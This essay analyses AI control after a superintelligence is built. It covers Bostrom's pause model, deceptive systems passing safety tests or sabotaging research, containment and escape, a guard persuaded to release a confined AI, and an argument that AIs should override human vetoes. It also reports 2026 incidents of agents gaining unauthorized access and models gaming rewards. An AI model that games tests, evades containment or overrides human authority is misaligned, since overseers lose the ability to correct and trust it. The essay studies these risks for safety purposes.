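*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, and should change their own values when they encounter good enough arguments. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a personal guest post while visiting Forethought, a research organization. The blogger is "very worried" that AIs might lock in the moral beliefs of people in the twenty-first century if they don't revise their values. The essay reasons that almost every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first that hadn't.

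The essay gives three reasons to expect AIs to decide better than people. They could be more virtuous, because their makers can aim for virtue and evolution did not. They could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to make decisions in a rapidly changing world. The author guesses that a future run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody guided by moral reasoning would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best. Much of the argument relies on these guesses, which depend on contested views about how much it matters to create huge numbers of happy digital minds.

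If Bentham's Bulldog is right, even people's authority may eventually become redundant. The essay compares a human veto over a superintelligence to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Bentham's Bulldog also expects people to ignore the advice they most need, just as many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong still eat it. For people who would rather keep their own values, the essay proposes a compromise in which humans control the solar system and AIs control the rest of the universe.

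The chess comparison works only if everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, but a superintelligence and the people it governs might disagree about what a good future is. *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research* adds that nobody knows how to train an AI to be good at philosophy, because people can't reliably judge the results. Experts can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether he was better than Hume, and non-alignment problems may require better philosophy than either man produced. In a comment, the author also distinguishes an AI that works out what is ethical and does it from one that does what people want, and says that almost all alignment research aims at the second kind.

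Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand over power to a superintelligence only after they have strong evidence that it isn't scheming, that it is good at philosophy, and that its values are stable but still open to argument. It should also have succeeded at less important jobs, such as running a company, and have advised people on high-stakes decisions for a while. So even under a plan that ends with AIs in charge, people have work to do between building a superintelligence and deferring to it.

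The essay also suggests a legal process that would let people take power back if the handoff came early. The process would probably work only if the AIs kept respecting it, so people would need good evidence about the AIs' motives before relying on it.

### Who may instruct the system

If people keep the power to correct the system, someone has to decide which people. Suppose a company's superintelligence is corrigible and does what its authorized instructors ask. The company has seven board members, including the chief executive, and each has a 5% chance of trying to use the system to seize power. If these chances are independent and any authorized attempt succeeds, the chance that someone seizes power is 5% when only the chief executive can instruct the system, and about 30% when every board member can do so alone.

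| Who can instruct the system | Chance that someone seizes power |
|---|---|
| The chief executive alone | 5% |
| Any board member alone | 30% |
| Any four board members together | 0.02% |

The calculation assumes that board members would decide independently whether to support a power grab, which is why requiring four of them to agree looks extremely safe. But if the chief executive chose most of them, for example, the chance that a majority would support the same power grab might be 2%. The board could bring in members from outside the company, or require a public body to approve certain instructions. It could also give many more people access to the system, which would make it harder for a small group to dominate everyone but easier for someone to use it to make a weapon.

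The superintelligence could help the board compare these arrangements, and might predict better than anyone which members would abuse their power. But it can't settle who should have authority over it, because a corrigible system is already under someone's authority when it gives advice. If that person is the chief executive, he could tell it to recommend an arrangement that keeps him in charge.

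The company could also train the system to refuse to help anyone seize power. People would then have to decide what counts as seizing power, and how sure the system must be before it refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its developers have told it to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that might be unconstitutional. A system that readily refuses orders protects people from a bad instructor, but it may also refuse a good instructor who is trying to correct its misunderstanding of the Constitution.

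The board could still choose an arrangement after the system exists, as long as nobody has already used the system to take control. Agreeing beforehand would be easier, because the chief executive wouldn't yet have a superintelligence to give up. In this example, changing from one instructor to four lowers the risk by three to five percentage points without any alignment research. This counts against the closure claim only if "catastrophe" includes people seizing power with an obedient AI.

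### Risk from other developers

An aligned system at one company doesn't make its rivals' systems safe. Suppose four other developers are close behind, and each has an independent 10% chance of building a system that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. If the leading company's system helps its rivals reduce their risk to 2% each, that chance falls to about 8%. The window for alignment work may therefore still be open for the world even after the leading company's staff can no longer make their own system safer.

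Redwood Research calls these outside dangers exogenous risks. To manage them after a handoff, AIs could publish better alignment methods, argue for new policies, or try to slow rivals through agreements or sabotage. They would also have to deal with terrorists who misuse AI and with dangers unrelated to AI. By default, managing these risks probably requires the AIs to stay ahead of rival projects.

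A superintelligence might do most of this work better than people. But a rival government may not trust even an excellent alignment method if another country's superintelligence designed it. The government might accept the method after its own scientists had tested it, and officials would still have to sign any agreement. People would also have to decide whether to authorize sabotage, which could start a war. These checks and decisions could lower the risk that remains after the first success.

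Rivals can also make the leader's own system less safe. Redwood Research notes that the total risk may sometimes be lower if the leader moves to AIs so capable that it can no longer be confident they are aligned, because only more capable AIs could slow its rivals in time. The leader would then have good reason not to trust its new system, and outside work on that system could matter again.

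## What outside work could do with a contained system

A company that doesn't trust its new system can keep it contained instead of releasing it. In the scene, the researchers have a finished superintelligence on an isolated cluster and a month before anyone decides what to do with it. During that month they can study, alter, or retrain the system, or delete it and start again if they think the next one would be better.

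Researchers with a contained superintelligence can study the system itself, whereas earlier researchers had to guess what one would be like. They can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one detail of the situation each time, and it remembers nothing of the earlier runs unless someone tells it about them. They can also compare it with copies saved earlier in its training to find out when a worrying habit first appeared. If retraining makes things worse, they can go back to the last good copy.

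All of this depends on the containment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to limit the harm an AI can do. Developers can confine its knowledge to one field, restrict the actions it can take, let it plan only a short way ahead, or have another AI check each action beforehand. But an AI that knows only about proteins, or can't plan beyond the next hour, is no longer a superintelligence. A company that wants to study a superintelligence therefore has to rely mainly on restricting and checking its actions. Restricting what the system can send out also limits what people can learn from it. We assume for now that the containment holds for as long as the company wants.

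### Bostrom's model of a pause

Bostrom includes the advantage of having the real system to study in his model of when to launch a superintelligence. In what he calls Phase 1, the system doesn't exist yet. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know which algorithms and designs will matter, which limits what they can test. Phase 2 begins when the system is ready to deploy and ends when the developer launches it. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

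To calculate how long a developer should wait, he needs a rate of progress for each part of Phase 2. If safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fraction $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a starting risk of $p_0$ has fallen to

$$p = p_0\,(1-g)^t.$$

The last column of the table applies his rates to a system that starts Phase 2 with a 50% risk.

| Phase | What researchers are doing | Length | Assumed fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
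|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Probing the real system while slowly raising its capabilities, and adding oversight | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | Still gaining from the real system, with help from advanced AI tools, but with the easiest improvements behind them | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | Running short of problems they can solve | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d | Doing basic research or developing new designs | No limit | 2% | 17% after ten years |

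In half of Bostrom's scenarios, the rate in Phase 2c is 10% instead of 5%, which would lower the risk to 15% by the end of that phase.

All these rates are assumptions. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the fastest progress at the start, but nobody could have measured the 70% or the 25%. He advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

He assumes a large windfall. During Phase 1, safety work lowers the risk by 5% or 10% a year. At 5%, researchers would need about seven years before the system exists to make as much progress as they make in the first 3.6 months afterwards. If that is even roughly right, the closure claim is badly wrong about contained systems. In the example, $\Delta$ is at least 24 percentage points on the day the system first exists, because 1.3 years of further work lowers the risk from 50% to 26%.

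### Why the pauses are short

Even with such a large windfall, Bostrom's tables mostly favor short pauses. Some of his results are below. The top of each column gives the risk if people launched the system today, before any further safety work.

| When the system first exists | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
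| In 5 years, with 5% safety progress a year until then | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| In 10 years, with 5% progress a year | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years, with 10% progress a year | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

If the risk is only 1%, the model favors launching immediately in every scenario.

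The same few pause lengths recur because they match the ends of the phases. Phase 2a ends after 3.6 months, Phase 2b after 1.3 years and Phase 2c after 6.3 years. Progress slows suddenly at each of these points, so waiting often stops being worthwhile there. If Bostrom had made Phase 2b last two years, many of the pauses would probably have been about a year longer. The tables therefore support a pause of months or a few years better than they support any particular length.

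It would also be a mistake to read the end of a pause as the point when the window closes. The model measures what is best for people who are alive today. They have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if the launch succeeds, so each year of waiting means that some of them die before they can benefit. The model also gives less weight to benefits that come later. Bostrom shows what this implies if life after a successful launch is so good that only reaching it matters. Waiting is then worthwhile only while the risk is above

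$$p^* = \frac{m+\rho}{m+\rho+r},$$

where $m$ is the yearly rate at which people die anyway (2.5%), $\rho$ is the rate at which the future counts for less (3%), and $r=-\ln(1-g)$ is the speed of safety progress. With his rates, the limit is about 4% in Phase 2a, 16% in Phase 2b and 52% in Phase 2c. So a developer who reached Phase 2c with a 50% risk should launch, even though five more years of work would lower the risk to 39%. The window would still be open by eleven points. (The settings behind the table of pauses are more cautious, so the limits there are lower.)

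His variations support this reading. If ordinary death rates fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause for a system that exists now and carries an 80% risk would grow from 6.3 years to 18. Safety work would be no more productive than before, but fewer people would die during the wait.

The results also change a lot if people care about future generations. A commenter reran the simplest version of the model, in which safety improves at a constant rate, and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. By the formula above, that would lower the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Other commenters objected more strongly to counting only people alive now. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that approach is the right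 view overall, only that it might be part of a more plausible one.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's model does often favor hurrying if developers can also choose how quickly to get through Phase 1. If the system would normally take five years to build and the initial risk is 50%, the best plan in the model is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." One commenter compares it to accelerating toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second.

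Hurrying is much riskier if there is no windfall. In the example, the risk at launch would be:

| Plan | Windfall as Bostrom assumes | No progress once the system exists |
|---|---|---|
| Build immediately, then pause for 1.3 years | 26% | 50% |
| Build in five years, then pause for 1.3 years | 20% | 39% |

Hurrying raises the risk by about six points with the windfall and eleven without it. If the closure claim is right, the pause achieves nothing, and people should do as much safety work as they can before building the system.

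### Whether the windfall extends to superintelligence

Bostrom treats human-level AI and superintelligence alike in his model. This may not affect his argument about death rates, but it could easily affect the windfall. People might learn a great deal from a contained system that is about as capable as they are, and much less from one that can outthink them.

Some of the benefits of having an actual system to study would probably remain, however intelligent it is. Once the system exists, researchers know its design and how its developers trained it, so they can stop preparing for other designs. They can also examine and directly change the numbers inside the network that determine its behavior.

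The rest depends on how the system behaves. In Phase 2a, researchers learn by probing the system, and they may also use its abilities to speed up their work. Both are straightforward if the system is honest or bad at lying. A scheming superintelligence might fake the behavior they study and sabotage the research it helps with. Researchers would then appear to make progress while finding and fixing only the faults the system let them find.

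Bostrom's description of Phase 2a suggests a partial answer. Researchers look for failures "while slowly ramping capabilities," so they don't start with the system at full strength. The company could train its system in stages, stop while it was still about as capable as the staff, and collect most of the windfall there. This would be a good reason to pause before superintelligence as well as after it. But the later pause might then be less productive than Bostrom's rates imply, and Yudkowsky's worry that lessons may not carry over to a more intelligent system would apply to everything people had learned at the earlier stage.

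### What a passed test is worth

The windfall depends heavily on testing, which Bostrom includes in a later version of his model. The developer doesn't know the system's risk of causing a catastrophe. At first, it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth. A system with risk $r$ fails the test with probability $r$, so a system with a 95% risk passes only one time in twenty.

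The developer can then use the results to decide when to launch. In the scenario where the system exists now, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Testing sometimes makes the launch safer and sometimes earlier. In one scenario, the average risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%, while the average wait doubles to about three years. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. The overall gains are small, at most 3.6% on his measure of expected benefit. He attributes this largely to his assumption that tests are infrequent and rather insensitive, and notes that real tests could also guide later safety work.

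A simplified example shows how much a developer can learn from such a test. Suppose nobody changes the system between tests, so its risk stays the same. Before any tests, the average of the seven possible risks is 50%. After $n$ passes in a row, it is

$$\frac{\sum r\,(1-r)^n}{\sum (1-r)^n},$$

where each sum covers the seven possible risks. After one pass the average falls to about 20%, and after two it falls to about 12%. The most dangerous kinds of system would probably have failed by then, so the system is probably one of the safer kinds.

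This assumes that dangerous systems fail tests at about the rate at which they would cause catastrophes. But a system planning a treacherous turn would pass the tests. Suppose instead that the three most dangerous kinds of system, with an 80%, 95% and 99% risk of causing a catastrophe, recognize the test and always pass.

| Tests passed | Average risk if no system games the test | Average risk if the three riskiest kinds always pass |
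|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 20% | 51% |
| Two | 12% | 53% |
| Ten | 4% | 61% |

When some systems may be deceptive, a pass slightly raises the estimated risk. A moderately safe system sometimes fails the test but a deceptive one never does, so a long perfect record makes deception more likely. A failure would lower the average risk to about 38%, because it would rule out the three worst kinds of system. A manager who didn't know that the test could be gamed would see ten passes and think the risk was 4% when it was really 61%. The testing would then have done harm, because the company might never have released the system without it.

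Even occasional failures would change this. If the three riskiest kinds fail one test in ten, and the tests are independent, ten passes lower the average to 38% and thirty lower it to 12%. People would need thirty tests to learn what two would have shown about systems that didn't deceive them. A company that has a month and can run the system as often as it likes might still manage this, if it can find thirty tests different enough to be roughly independent.

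Most of the value of outside work on a contained system therefore depends on tests that the system can't game. Without them, researchers can still retrain the system but can't tell whether the retraining worked.

Recent evidence is discouraging, though it comes from present models. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they can tell. To catch misbehavior, people read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers warned that this reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reaches its answer and could become less informative as training methods change. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any present model at recognizing tests and at controlling what its overseers read.

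Some tests are harder to game than others. A system has much less control over what researchers find when they examine its internal workings than over the answers it gives. Earlier copies of the system, from before it was clever enough to deceive anyone, may have the same aims and show them more openly. Researchers can also keep some tests out of training, so the system never practices passing them. None of these methods is reliable enough yet to settle whether a system is scheming. But research can improve them before a superintelligence exists, so outside work done by then could determine how much the company achieves in its month.

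### Answers that people can check

People can sometimes use a system's work without deciding whether to trust the system. For example, if it reports a flaw in the company's monitoring software, an engineer can reproduce the flaw on a test machine, fix it and confirm that it is gone, whatever the system's reason for reporting it.

Formal proofs are the clearest case. The system writes a mathematical proof in a language a computer can read, and a separate program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checking program can be short enough for a person to understand completely, even if the proof is a million lines long. If the program works properly and accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, no matter how hostile the system is.

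The company could even keep staff from reading the proofs, so that they would pose a question and see only whether the checker had accepted an answer. A hundred such results contain at most 100 bits of information, about as much as a sentence or two of English. This limit would greatly reduce the danger that Yudkowsky sees in letting a superintelligence write to people, though the system could still influence them a little by choosing which problems to solve.

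But safety work includes many questions that nobody knows how to state as theorems. It's possible to state mathematically that a program never changes a certain file, but not that the next model won't deceive anyone, until somebody defines deception in a way that covers every case. Bengio and colleagues say it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behavior formally without listing all the possible cases. They compare the problem to writing a law with no loopholes. A system could prove exactly what people asked for and still leave them exposed to something they hadn't thought to ask about.

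Even a well-chosen theorem is about a mathematical description of a computer, not the computer itself. A proof that a program can't change a file might assume that the hardware never produces errors. Engineers would have to check that assumption separately, and a superintelligence might know of exceptions they don't know about.

Checking also catches false claims more easily than omissions. If the system knows of ten flaws in the monitoring software and reports nine, the engineers will confirm that all nine are real and may conclude that it is being helpful. To rule out a tenth, they would have to prove that no other flaws exist, which is usually much harder than proving that one does. The company would still benefit from fixing the nine flaws, but it couldn't treat the reports as a reason to trust the system.

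No one knows how much of the work people can check this way. The checkable part probably includes a good deal of computer security, since engineers can test most claims about whether a program can be broken. It includes much less of the conceptual research that Carlsmith worries about, and it doesn't include the question of what goals the system has.

### An assistant without goals

For questions that nobody can turn into a theorem, people could use a different kind of AI, such as the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose. They think the greatest danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, meaning the capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. Their system would understand the world very well but have no goals to pursue in it.

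The Scientist AI would have a world model that generates theories to explain what people have observed, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. In the scene, the researchers might ask how likely their superintelligence is to copy itself if they connect it to the internet. The Scientist AI might answer "between 5% and 30%" and list its reasons. The researchers, or another AI, could then ask it to justify each reason in more detail.

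Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help human scientists, to help build safer superintelligent systems, and as a guardrail for AIs that do have goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance of harm from each action that another AI proposed, and would allow the action only if

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{action, situation}) < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the highest risk that people are willing to accept. This limit would have to be very low. If a system took 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. With a limit of one in a million, it would be about 1%. The guardrail would therefore have to estimate very small probabilities accurately, for actions unlike any that people had seen before.

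A system that only makes predictions could still affect the world. If it predicted that a candidate would win an election, some people might change their votes. Bengio and colleagues propose having it predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also keep its training separate from any interaction with the real world, so that it couldn't learn that some answers benefit it more than others.

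They claim that such a system would get safer with more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution, which is to give the correct probabilities, and more computing power would bring it closer to that solution. They argue that today's AIs, by contrast, tend to become more deceptive as developers train them with more computing power. Their argument is a reason to think the approach could work for very capable systems, but it doesn't show how close a real system would get to the best solution, or how it would behave until then. The paper is a research plan and doesn't report on a finished Scientist AI.

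If the plan worked, it would also weaken the dilemma behind the closure claim. Premise 3 assumes that an inadequately aligned superintelligence has aims to protect. A superintelligent Scientist AI would have no such aims, so it would have no reason to resist when people corrected its mistakes. A skeptic would say that goals tend to emerge in any system clever enough to do science. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk and try to design against it.

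Even a working Scientist AI would do only part of what the company needs. It could estimate the chance that the superintelligence is scheming, but people would still have to retrain the superintelligence or decide to delete it. They would also have to decide which outcomes count as harm and choose the limit. If the superintelligence proposed something too complicated for the Scientist AI to understand, a well-designed Scientist AI would report that it was very uncertain. The company would then have to refuse many harmless, useful proposals along with the dangerous ones, or raise its limit and accept more risk.

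The company would also need to have its Scientist AI before the month began. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available at each stage of AI development matters even if AIs do most or all of the alignment work. With a trusted assistant, a few dozen researchers might check a hundred proofs and run thirty tests in a month, but they couldn't expect to invent the assistant in that time too.

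## Whether containment would last long enough

The system might not stay on the isolated cluster for the whole month. It could escape, or its owners could let it out. Outside work therefore needs containment that holds against a system cleverer than the people who built it, and owners who are willing to wait.

### A theorem about predicting harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

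Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine correctly whether any given program will eventually halt. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose there is a procedure that examines any program and its input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether running the program will harm people.
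2. Take any program, T. Write a second program that runs T and then, if T stops, runs a routine that harms people.
3. T only performs calculations inside an isolated computer, so it harms nobody. The second program therefore causes harm if T stops, and not otherwise.
4. Ask the procedure whether the second program is harmful. "Yes" means that T stops, and "no" means that it runs forever.
5. The procedure would then solve the halting problem for every program, which Turing showed is impossible. So the procedure can't exist.

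They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that at least one action open to it harms people. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would require the procedure in step 1, so they conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

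### What the theorem leaves open

The proof rules out a universal harm-checker. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, even the best possible checker would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate." The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is compatible with the proof because it only estimates probabilities.

People could also use a checker that blocks any program it can't prove harmless within, say, a day. It would block many harmless programs, but it would never allow a harmful one as long as its definition of harm was right. The theorem shows only that a checker can't avoid both kinds of mistake.

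The isolated cluster doesn't need a harm-checker, because a missing internet connection blocks harmless and harmful messages alike. The proof itself relies on isolation in step 3, where T is harmless because it has no contact with the outside world. The theorem is more of a problem when the company decides whether to release the system. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the theorem by imagining a perfectly contained superintelligence and asking whether experts could guarantee that it was safe to let out.

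The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release about the paper, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, therefore claims more than the proof shows. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research center on existential risk, points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not every possible program. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, anyone can predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops.

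Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. Engineers have proved that some restricted programs are safe, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence would be far too general for these methods, because it would take in the state of the world and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that people could design even a very capable AI not to run arbitrary programs. That may be true, but current AI agents constantly write and run new programs, and a company that adopted this design would have to give up an ability it sells.

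CSER also says that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This is reassuring about ordinary software, since few programmers would make the effort. But a hostile superintelligence might, if it knew that people would check its programs before running them.

For a real computer, the difficulty is mostly how long the check would take. Turing's proof is about machines with unlimited memory, but the company's cluster has a fixed amount. In principle, someone could work out everything a machine with limited memory would ever do, but this could take far longer than the age of the universe. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, notes that checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network belongs to a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problems grow. He is skeptical that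 anyone can guarantee alignment, but he grants that worst-case results like these don't make every restricted system hard to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues give an example of how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. The best five-state machine known runs for 47,176,870 steps, and when their paper appeared, nobody had proved that it was the busy beaver for its size. An online group of mathematicians and programmers proved it in 2024. People can therefore settle particular cases that no general method covers, but this one took decades, and a superintelligence would be far more complicated.

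### Broader claims that control is impossible

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that no method can give people full control of advanced AI. He complains that safety researchers assume the problem is solvable, though nobody has proved it. He focuses on what he considers the worst likely case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can completely verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that some kinds of control may work in some situations. But he thinks partial control is usually not enough, and that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety."

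The lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that control is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy's standard is also much stricter than the one that matters here. If outside work lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 30% to 18%, the system still isn't safe, but $\Delta$ is twelve points, so the window is open.

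Yampolskiy says it is generally agreed that limits on what a system can do are at best temporary. The researchers with the isolated cluster could accept this, because they need the limits only until they finish their work. He also thinks developers probably have to shape a system's motives while designing it, not after deploying it. The researchers may still be able to do this, because they haven't deployed their system and can retrain it.

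Redwood Research also thinks that "once systems are sufficiently capable, control becomes infeasible." By control, it means precautions that would work even if the AI were scheming as cleverly as possible. It states the prediction as a judgement, without proof, and a footnote sets aside the possibility of using somewhat weaker, trusted AIs to control a powerful one. It is mostly discussing deployed AIs, which are harder to control than a system on a sealed cluster.

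If Redwood is right, the company may have chosen a bad time for its pause. Redwood advises developers who can delay only briefly to spend relatively more of that time at the highest level of capability they can make somewhat safe, which could be the highest level they can control. A month with a system slightly below that level might be more useful than a month with a superintelligence slightly above it.

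### Security and usefulness

People can almost always make containment stronger by making the system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but like burying the system underground, this would limit its usefulness. In 2012, Yampolskiy proposed a less drastic option, which is to let the system answer only yes or no.

Open-ended conversation is more dangerous. In a 2002 experiment, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded his guard to let him out, using only text. This was a game with little at stake, and a real guard would have much stronger reasons to refuse, but a superintelligence could also be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

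Even under very strict containment, the researchers could learn a fair amount from the system's yes-or-no answers and internal workings. But the company would earn nothing from the system while it was contained, which would make it harder for the company to wait.

### How long developers waited in 2026

No company has had a superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence about how long a company would contain one. Events in 2026 offer indirect evidence about developers' willingness to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back parts of their work that year, and agents being tested gained access to outside computer systems without authorization.

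OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. It said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

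OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release because Astra was the first model it rated as having a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

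OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after another incident. It resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, on September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halted rollout is the closest case to the scene, since the company had a new model and decided to hold it back.

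Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes several delays. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks models train on, for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Over the summer, it paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review.

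The longest delay with a fixed length came on November 30. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January, giving it six more weeks for safety work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future ones. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

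These companies accepted some expensive delays, and at least some of the delays led to better safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for instance, describes how limited internal use of a model revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and used what it had learned to write new tests. This is a small example of useful safety work on a system that already existed, though the model was nowhere near a superintelligence.

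But the delays were short and partial. The two training pauses at OpenAI and the six-week delay at Anthropic each lasted less than half of the 3.6 months that Bostrom assigns to the most productive part of his pause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary written at the time of the summer pauses, points out that both companies stopped only the parts of their work that they couldn't yet trust. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable." He wants developers to slow down enough to make progress safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

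Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), argues that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and that the length of the delay isn't what matters. This is sensible, but much then depends on who decides that a company has met those standards.

In 2026 outsiders got a limited look at OpenAI's internal systems. METR investigated the company's July incident and, according to Großmann, called it a "misalignment incident." In October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in those systems, found in a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)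 reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. A company can evidently believe its containment is stronger than it is, and present systems are much easier to contain than a superintelligence would be.

### The pressure to release

No outside body forced either company to wait for any fixed period. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Its new policy lists public safety goals, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes them as "no hard commitments." Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its promises if other developers didn't make similar ones.

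Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic went public on November 19, and by the end of the month its value had fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. It announced its longest delay eleven days after the sale, so this pressure doesn't always prevent delays. A company's employees can also push for delay. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe they can safely release their unreleased models.

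Redwood Research gives an example of how a company's leaders might reason. They could prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance that it then takes over, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of a takeover. The first option gives them a 63% chance of building it without a takeover, about three times the chance under the second. But it also exposes everyone else to a 27% chance of a takeover by the company's system. Leaders who care a lot about who builds superintelligence first could therefore take a risk that most people would refuse.

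Anthropic distinguishes between a company choosing to put safety ahead of speed and an arrangement that covers the whole field. A company can delay a release without anyone's agreement, but it can't stop its rivals from using the time to catch up. Proposals for long international delays are meant to solve this problem.

It is hard to say whether a company would wait longer with a superintelligence than these companies did in 2026, because none of the 2026 cases involved a system that could have defeated humanity. A superintelligence would be worth far more, and the first company to release one might expect to stay ahead permanently. But a release could be fatal, so the staff, the government and the leaders' own families would all have a reason to insist on more time.

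### When waiting stops helping

Even a patient company has to decide when another month would do more harm than good. Suppose that releasing the system today carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that outside work halves this risk every three months. Suppose also that containment has a 2% chance of failing each month, and that any failure is catastrophic. If the company waits $t$ months and then releases the system, the total risk is

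$$1 - (1-f)^t\,(1-r_t), \qquad r_t = 0.30 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/3},$$

where $f$ is the monthly chance that containment fails and $r_t$ is the risk of releasing the system at that time. The table also shows what happens if containment is more or less reliable.

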